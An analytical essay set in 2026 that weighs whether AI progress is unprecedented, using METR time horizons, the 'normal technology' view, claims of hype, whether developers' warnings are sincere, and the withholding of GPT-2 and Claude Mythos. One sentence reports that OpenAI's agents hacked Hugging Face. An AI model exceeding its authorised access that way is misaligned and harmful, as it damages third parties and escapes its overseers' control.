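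Knowing more about AI may not reassure people either. Of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about it, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%). Respondents rated their own knowledge, so these figures are weak evidence about real experts, but they resemble the mixture of hope and dread that Axios found among insiders.

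### What METR's time horizons measure

Arguments about the pace of AI often come down to one measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and generally takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

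P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's time horizon. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

The hours in a model's time horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model is usually several times faster on those it completes. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day of anyone's job, because the tasks are mostly computing tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR also compares the models with people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, and an employee who knows the code would often be much quicker.

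In March 2025, the longest horizon was about one hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours. That is about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27) in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

METR's own estimate is 3.6 months. At that rate, one hour would have grown to about 47 hours in the same time. The 4.2 figure is based on only two points, whereas METR fits a trend to many models. The task sets also differ, which can change the score of the same model. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set, and in November it used new and harder tasks.

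The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, because the ratios between horizons stay the same. However, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

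### Which meaning the time horizons support

The rise from one hour to 27 is good evidence of a new level, at least on computing tasks that a program can mark.

It is also fairly good evidence of a break from AI's own trend, if that trend is measured from 2019. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR measured. Growth seems to have sped up gradually. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate shows no slowdown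 yet.

Anyone who starts the comparison later will see much less of a break. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) both give the original doubling time as four months, and Faisal concludes that the exponential trend "has not broken". Doubling every 3.6 months is only slightly faster than doubling every four, but nearly twice as fast as doubling every seven.

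Time horizons don't support the claim that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, because nobody has a comparable series for electricity or the internet. It is hard to imagine what such a series would contain.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to any claim of acceleration. AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Lengthening the horizon from 16 hours to 32 may be a larger or smaller improvement than lengthening it from one hour to two. Researchers can say that horizons are doubling faster, but they cannot conclude that "AI is improving twice as fast" without assuming that every doubling is an equal improvement.

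### Those who see a break with the past

Mowshowitz thinks the break with precedent has already begun. His main evidence is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. This loop is not entirely new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But people did most of the thinking, and Mowshowitz expects AI to take over much more of it.

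The evidence from inside Anthropic bears directly on the trend, but it covers one company, and Lewis's objection applies to the index behind it.

Informed people have also found AI running ahead of their forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from five for the model before it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast "much too conservative". METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best figure was 27 hours, so the January guess now looks rather good, although the tasks had changed by then. The guess already allowed for some acceleration, so the result fits a faster trend better than a runaway one.

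Another argument is that AI is different in kind from earlier technologies. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything a human can. Every earlier machine replaced some kinds of work but left others for people to move into, while an AI that could do all of it would leave none. The post suggests reaching that point by paying people to record themselves doing whatever tasks AI can't yet do, then training the next model on the recordings.

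By December 2026, AI had not covered the full range. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the gap is closing. On the test-design tasks, METR placed newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. These results count against the claim that AI can already do everything, but they don't refute theahura, whose claim is about where the abilities will stop.

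### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the best-known alternative to the view that AI progress is unprecedented. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and contrast it with treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Narayanan made the case again in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show. The episode, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, summed it up as the view that AI is similar enough to past revolutions for them to serve as a guide.

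In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, though people often take their view for a prediction that AI will disappoint. They also warn that readers who came round to the view because GPT-5 was a let-down may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI has reached a new level, and even that it has broken from its own trend. But they deny that it has escaped the constraints that slowed earlier technologies, since organisations still have to learn how to use it.

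Evidence on how people use AI therefore matters more to their thesis than benchmark records do, and much of that evidence supports it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the text of a talk to fellow historians, Lee Vinsel (2026) finds the spread of generative AI so ordinary as to be boring. NORC's figures show fast growth, but three years after ChatGPT appeared, 38% of Americans still never used AI in their personal lives. Even rapid adoption would be hard to compare with that of electricity, because a chatbot reaches people through phones and networks they already have, while electricity needed wires to every house.

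*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own staff's work. The trend implied that the best models could complete tasks about 26.7 hours long at the start of September. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, this is 133 times the task length in OpenAI's data and 177 times that in Google's. Those ratios imply tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

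The ratios are uncertain. Naam had to convert scores from a different index into time horizons, some of the tasks that staff set may have been impossible, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published similar data. But even a much smaller gap would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ability on a test turns into useful work slowly.

METR's findings at Anthropic are the hardest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. If AI is responsible for most of a twofold speed-up in research, then at least one organisation has learned to use it very quickly. They could answer that the usual delays are least likely at a company staffed by the people who built the technology. That answer is fair for now, but it would become weak if other industries showed the same speed-up.

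Some critics of AI also dislike the label "normal technology". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects the word "normal" and treats its use as rhetorical. People can refuse to call AI normal without accepting the developers' view of what it can do.

### The case that this is repeated hype

A third group of commentators thinks the public has heard such claims before. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it was too good at finding security flaws for general release, the writer Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that this ability was not new. He cited a 2024 study in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign found that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, and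 it said Mythos found "thousands". On a standard cybersecurity test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos scored 83.1%, which Newport called solid incremental progress.

Newport drew on a round-up by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry. In it, one security researcher noted that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser worked only when certain common protections were switched off. Other tests seemed to show that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

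Newport is right that Mythos was not the first model to find security flaws. This makes it harder to call Mythos a break from trend, but it isn't evidence against a new level of ability. The 16-point rise also means that failures roughly halved, from 33.4% of the test for Opus 4.6 to 16.9% for Mythos. Lewis's point about the missing unit applies here too, because the same two scores can support "incremental" or "dramatic".

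The evidence from cheap models is weaker than Newport made it sound. A reader replied under the article that Aisle, the firm behind the experiment, had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Mythos, by contrast, had to search whole programs. Aisle, in its own report, called the results an upper bound on what the models would manage alone. The reader also pointed out that two of Newport's examples came from the same experiment, one through the researcher who ran it and the other through a chief executive who had quoted it.

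The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues made a more sweeping criticism in 2021, when they compared language models to "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without understanding them. This is a claim about what the models are, so a longer time horizon cannot settle it. But people often infer from it that the models can only repackage what others have written, and by December 2026 that inference was very hard to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found new weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, and public models were completing programming tasks that would take a skilled person days.

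A company's models may have improved even if its warnings are marketing. METR and Epoch AI test public models, so the evidence that these models have reached a new level does not depend on developers' claims. Newport's advice to wait for independent checks has little downside for public models, but when only the developer can use a model, following it means forming no view until the company gives outsiders access.

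## Are developers' warnings sincere or marketing?

When a developer warns about a model that only its own staff can use, people have to judge the warning mostly by what they think of the developer. Many suspect that the warning is an advertisement. Sam Altman's jibe about "fear-based marketing" is a well-known version of this argument, but others had worked out most of it years earlier, and the people who make it today disagree about most other things.

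### How a warning could help the company that gives it

Before ChatGPT existed, Vinsel (2021) used the word "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and only changes the predicted outcome from wonderful to terrible. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* (Belshaw) connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps promoting to investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds unintentionally tells advertisers that Meta's advertisements work.

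Vinsel was complaining about critics. In the marketing argument, companies can also make the frightening claims themselves. Vice's *Big Tech wants you to think AI will kill us all*, an interview with Vinsel, applied this idea to AI.

A dangerous model has to be a capable one, so some critics see developers' warnings as marketing. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, listed the incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, in the newsletter The Batch. If a technology could destroy the world, Ng wrote, "it has to be worth a lot", and frightening people is an inexpensive way to get them talking about you. Three days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". BBC Future made a similar case that month in *Why AI companies want you to be afraid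 of them*. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC the warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

Investors are a valuable audience for such claims. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might soon build its own successors and said the world should keep the option of slowing down. Three days earlier, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also remarked on the timing, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". The timing proves little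 by itself. Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a major warning every two or three months in 2026, and a planned share sale would give a company that believed its warning no reason to withhold it.

Warnings may also lead to laws that hurt competitors. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) explains his charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules then drive out start-ups and open-source models. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies they were free to slow down, but should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form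 a cartel". Ng partly agrees, saying that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including those that give their models away.

Finally, talk of future catastrophe may draw attention away from harm AI is doing now. Bender's examples are environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Undark published the related argument that a company sacrifices far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with an existing one. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers whose executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. The cigarette makers responded to evidence against their product by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies avoid regulation by filling the debate with future risks.

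Sacks thinks developers' warnings lead to regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they prevent it. Both could be partly right if companies want strict rules for hypothetical models in exchange for loose rules on the models they already sell. If so, their lobbying should show evidence of that trade.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich. The participants read news headlines. Some presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, some covered its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others covered its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants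 were about each kind of risk.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Hoes announced the result by saying that people put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* observes that someone who describes the risk in those words was probably not hoping to vindicate the people who warn about it.

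These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that talk of extinction uses it up. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Kayser-Bril, whose complaint is also about what governments do. A legislature has limited time to debate AI, so one bill can displace another even if voters care about both. And people who read a few headlines in a survey may react differently from people who have heard the same warning for years.

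### What warnings cost, and who else gives them

Frightening the public is a risky way to sell a product. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, complained in August 2026 that Amodei was turning people against AI and feeding opposition to data centres, and asked him to present the technology more positively. Ng also worries about public distrust of AI. His *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* cites an Edelman survey in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, and mentions local protests that stopped Google from building a data centre in Indiana. He blames some of the distrust on leading companies that compare their products to nuclear weapons.

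Warnings that do this much damage look like poor marketing for the industry, but a warning could still benefit the company that gives it, because that company gets the publicity while the whole industry shares the distrust.

In his answer to Baker, Amodei wrote that AI leaders' warnings were not the main cause of the public's negative view of AI, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust". If he is right, the warnings have lost Anthropic little goodwill, and its defenders can't point to lost goodwill as proof of sincerity. The warnings don't seem to have frightened off customers either. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter, to more than $11.5 billion. A reputation for caution may even help the company sell to businesses, as Kahn (2026) suggested in January in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay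 on how AI 'will test' humanity*.

Particular decisions offer better evidence of sacrifice. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly agrees, saying that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

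Many of the people who warn about AI held their views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was publishing research on AI risks in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. Jack Clark, who co-wrote *When AI Builds Itself*, was explaining in 2019 why OpenAI considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Tech Trenches, though critical of Anthropic, concludes that Clark is not cynical and "keeps arriving at the same honest concern". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong in 2009, and its users were worrying about AI long before chatbots were on sale. Warnings from 2009 or 2016 can't have been intended to raise Anthropic's share price. But what the company says about a particular model in 2026 may still be inaccurate, since someone with a long-standing fear may be too quick to see it confirmed.

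People outside the companies give similar warnings. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but so did Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, as Time reported. Former employees have also given warnings, at some risk to themselves. In June 2024, thirteen former OpenAI employees published a letter saying that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

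Academics and former employees have incentives too. Ng mentions the attention that alarming statements attract and the business of helping companies comply with new safety laws. But the marketing argument can't explain why people with no AI models to sell reach the same conclusion.

Whether the charge of regulatory capture holds depends on which rules a company asks for. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training spend. In his November essay he said federal law should set a minimum, states should be free to go further in most areas, and companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm caused by their negligence. A company seeking protection would normally want a single national rule and immunity for following it.

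Some evidence counts against Amodei. Even rules that exempt small firms can burden a rival that has just grown past the limit. Kahn concedes that large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over more customers, though he points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its regulations. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic was missing from a July letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company said it had never advocated banning them, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale copying of its models' abilities.

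### Why mixed motives don't settle the question

AI developers may benefit commercially when people believe their warnings about coming capabilities. They may also know more about those capabilities than the public does, and the warnings may be true. A commercial motive is a reason to check the warnings, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

Sacks says that the warnings serve Anthropic's interests, and he also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Ng lists the incentives but cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about the merits of a policy.

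People can also come to believe what they benefit from saying. Ng describes people who start with mild statements about danger, receive praise or attention, become more alarmist, and then feel obliged to be consistent. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggests that Elon Musk and the financier Sam Bankman-Fried gained publicity from talking about an AI apocalypse, but allows that they might have believed in it. If incentives can produce sincere alarm, they could have influenced Amodei even if he means what he says.

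Motives affect how much a statement should change someone's mind. A company that profits from announcing a powerful model might announce one even if it didn't have one, and the more likely that is, the weaker the announcement is as evidence that the company has one.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is easy to make whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that would be too difficult or expensive for someone who did not mean it, so it is evidence of sincerity. A student's claim that she works hard is cheap talk, but finishing a difficult degree is a costly signal because a lazy student would find it much harder to do.

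A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a developer announces that an unreleased model can do something remarkable, and that before the announcement an outsider thought there was a 20% chance that it could. If the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that the developer would announce it. If the claim is false, there is still a 30% chance, because announcements are good for business. The probability after the announcement is:

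P(true | announced) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

In 100 hypothetical cases of this kind, the model has the ability in 20, and the developer announces it in 18 of those. The model lacks the ability in the other 80, but the developer still announces it in 24 of them. An outsider therefore hears 42 announcements, of which 18 are true.

Now suppose that courts or customers punish false claims, and the chance of a false announcement falls from 30% to 5%. The 24 false announcements become 4, so 18 out of 22 announcements are true. The outsider's belief rises to 82%, even though the developer has said the same thing and nobody has looked at the model.

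The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely someone is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false. In the first case it is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, and in the second it is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. The table adds two other cases.

| Situation | Chance of announcing if true | Chance of announcing if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer would announce it either way | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
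| False claims go unpunished, but are less common | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Punishment deters most false claims | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| Punishment also deters some true claims | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |

In the first row, a developer would say the same thing whatever was true, which is the pure marketing argument. Someone who believes this should ignore the announcement completely, but should not take it as evidence that the model is weak. In the last row, punishment makes honest developers more cautious too, so the public hears fewer announcements, though each one is still quite convincing.

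Punishing false claims makes a developer's true announcements more believable, because a developer that is lying expects a larger penalty than an honest one. A penalty that fell equally on both would not help people tell them apart. Penalties also deter lies better than mistakes, since a developer that sincerely overestimates its model does not expect to be punished.

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their largest models. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. Amodei has since said he opposed a pause at that time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. His reason may be a good one. Two months after the letter, the heads of the leading companies signed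 the statement on extinction, but it asked them to give up nothing, so their signatures are little evidence of how worried they were.

### How costly the acts of 2026 were

Signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July, carried little risk for most signatories, because few people endanger their careers by publicly agreeing with their own chief executive. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a statement of support from OpenAI.

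The request was also mild. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the letter did not ask anyone to stop.

Some signatories may still have expected trouble. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made that day, with 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures, so nearly a quarter of those who signed did not want the public to know. The letter is good evidence that concern is common inside the companies, because so many people who work on the models chose to sign when they could have ignored it. But it is weak evidence that they would make sacrifices over that concern, because signing carried little risk, especially for those who did so anonymously.

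Amodei's calls for a slowdown were mostly conditional. In June, Anthropic offered to pause only if other frontier companies verifiably did the same. Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Sacks answered that the companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

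A company can have a good reason to make such an offer conditional. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. A sincere company would therefore make a conditional offer, but so would an insincere one that expected its rivals to refuse, because it would never have to keep its word. The offers are therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's sincerity, although they would become more informative if the rivals accepted.

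Amodei made one part of the September plan unconditional, committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He wrote that the company had begun working with them by late November. This does not slow AI development, but it is a real risk for a company with something to hide. METR, which Amodei gave as an example of a suitable evaluator, has already publicly criticised Anthropic for understating how much AI was speeding up its research. Sacks has questioned METR's independence, and the commitment is worth less if Anthropic can choose evaluators who are likely to be lenient.

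Of these acts, delaying the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks was the greatest sacrifice, if it happened as Amodei described. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay. According to figures Kahn reported, the company's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, or about $6 billion a month. If the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, the annual rate would be about $9 billion lower than otherwise until Anthropic caught up. The true cost is probably much smaller, because existing models continue to sell, Anthropic can keep improving them, and the next model's release may not slip by the full six weeks. Anthropic was also not slowing down alone, since OpenAI had paused some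 of its training in August after its agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run slows AI by far less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The forecasters thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. For the same reason, the delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks relative to its rivals.

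Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research could matter more. If the company kept waiting as AI research became automated, the forecasters expect that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For now, Anthropic has promised only an experiment, which it can end when the wait becomes expensive.

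Under StanislavKrym's post about the six-week delay, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, answered that using a public announcement as cover for racing ahead would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. This is a reasonable argument that lying about the delay would have been risky for Anthropic, but it assumes that an employee who knew the original schedule would be willing to speak up.

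## What happened when developers held back a model or a finding?

When a company withholds a model it considers dangerous, outsiders can't use the best means of checking how dangerous it is. They can often check later, so past cases offer some evidence about how far to believe such claims. OpenAI held back the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In December 2026 both companies held back the details of weaknesses their researchers had found in internet cryptography.

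### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Given the opening of a text, the model wrote a plausible continuation, sometimes several paragraphs long. OpenAI published a paper, some samples and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write fake news stories, impersonate others online and produce spam. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to *Mythical monster* (2026), an article about Mythos that looks back at the episode.

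Many researchers laughed at OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model. One joked on Reddit about whether to withhold a model that could read handwritten digits, a standard student exercise, in case someone misused it. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear about a kind of model that other groups were also studying, while making its own work harder to reproduce. The samples OpenAI published were little help for judging the full model, because OpenAI had chosen them. The most famous, a news report about English-speaking unicorns, took the model ten tries.

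OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then outsiders no longer needed OpenAI for a model of that size, because two recent graduates of Brown University had built and released one in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI had described GPT-2's abilities fairly accurately, since the full model wrote about as well as the samples suggested. Its fears about misuse seem less justified, because little happened even after August, when anyone with enough computing power could run the copy of the model. The delay can't explain that, although OpenAI's supporters could say it gave people time to prepare.

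Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* named GPT-2 as the last model that a major developer had considered too dangerous for the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all signed OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 before moving to Anthropic. He accused them of using the same strategy for seven years, which he summed up as "scare, hype, release".

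When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Few people remember that, and those who cite the case usually say that OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release. A developer planning a cautious announcement now might reasonably expect the public to forget its caveats too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because hackers could use it to exploit security flaws very quickly. Instead, in an arrangement it called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 40 or 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair important software first. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source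 security organisations. The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, because a company can supply its own product for less than it charges.

Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. It also said the model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, where its previous best model had produced two. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie, slightly overstated the first claim by describing thousands of flaws "across every major operating system and browser". As a reader pointed out in a comment, Anthropic had claimed only that some of the thousands were in those systems.

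#### What Anthropic published and what it left out

Anthropic published a great deal about Claude Mythos. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a video by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, condensed 303 pages into 21 minutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported "a striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Schneier, a security expert, still thought the public had seen only a selection of the best results.

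Schneier thought the most important omission was the rate of false alarms. Suppose two models each find 100 real flaws, but one reports 120 flaws in total and the other 10,000. The first would be extraordinary, while the second would need a team of experts to find and discard 9,900 mistakes. A company could publish the same 100 successes for either. Anthropic did report that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time. Schneier called this impressive but incomplete, because it did not show how many of the model's unfiltered findings were wrong. He added that researchers testing similar models had seen them report convincing flaws in code that programmers had already corrected.

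Schneier took Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back as evidence of seriousness and did not accuse the company of bad faith. He objected mainly to a private company deciding alone whose software to protect first. He also thought that a few dozen large firms could not replace specialists in fields such as medical devices or industrial control systems, where Mythos had probably been trained on less code and would need an expert's help.

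#### The critics disagreed with one another

Marcus was more doubtful about the danger itself. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he bet that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic said, though he had not used it. He relied partly on Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, whose thread of objections he recommended to readers.

Other critics thought the restrictions did harm. *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, collected several of their views a month after the announcement. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, said that the model was not too dangerous to release and that hoarding it left the real problem unsolved. His argument assumes that wide release would help defenders more than attackers, which nobody could establish without knowing what the model could do.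 Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained of "very bold claims that we can't assess". That complaint would hold even if every claim was true, because it is about whether outsiders could check them.

Aisle, a firm run by former Anthropic researcher Stanislav Fort, found some of the same flaws as Mythos using small public models. Those models had help that Mythos did not, but the experiment showed that part of the ability was already available to attackers. Fort had a business reason to make this point, since Aisle sells security that does not depend on access to Mythos.

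#### What people with access found

The organisations with access could check more, but few would talk to The New York Times. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said Mythos was significantly more powerful than existing systems in certain areas and better at combining separate flaws into one attack. Cisco was a partner in the project, so Grieco was not a neutral source.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with less reason to flatter Anthropic, tested Mythos soon after the announcement and judged it a step up from earlier models in simulated attacks. The test networks had no defenders trying to stop the model, so the results don't show how Mythos would do against a well-protected company. The findings make it hard to dismiss the announcement as invention, but they don't establish that releasing the model publicly would have been a disaster.

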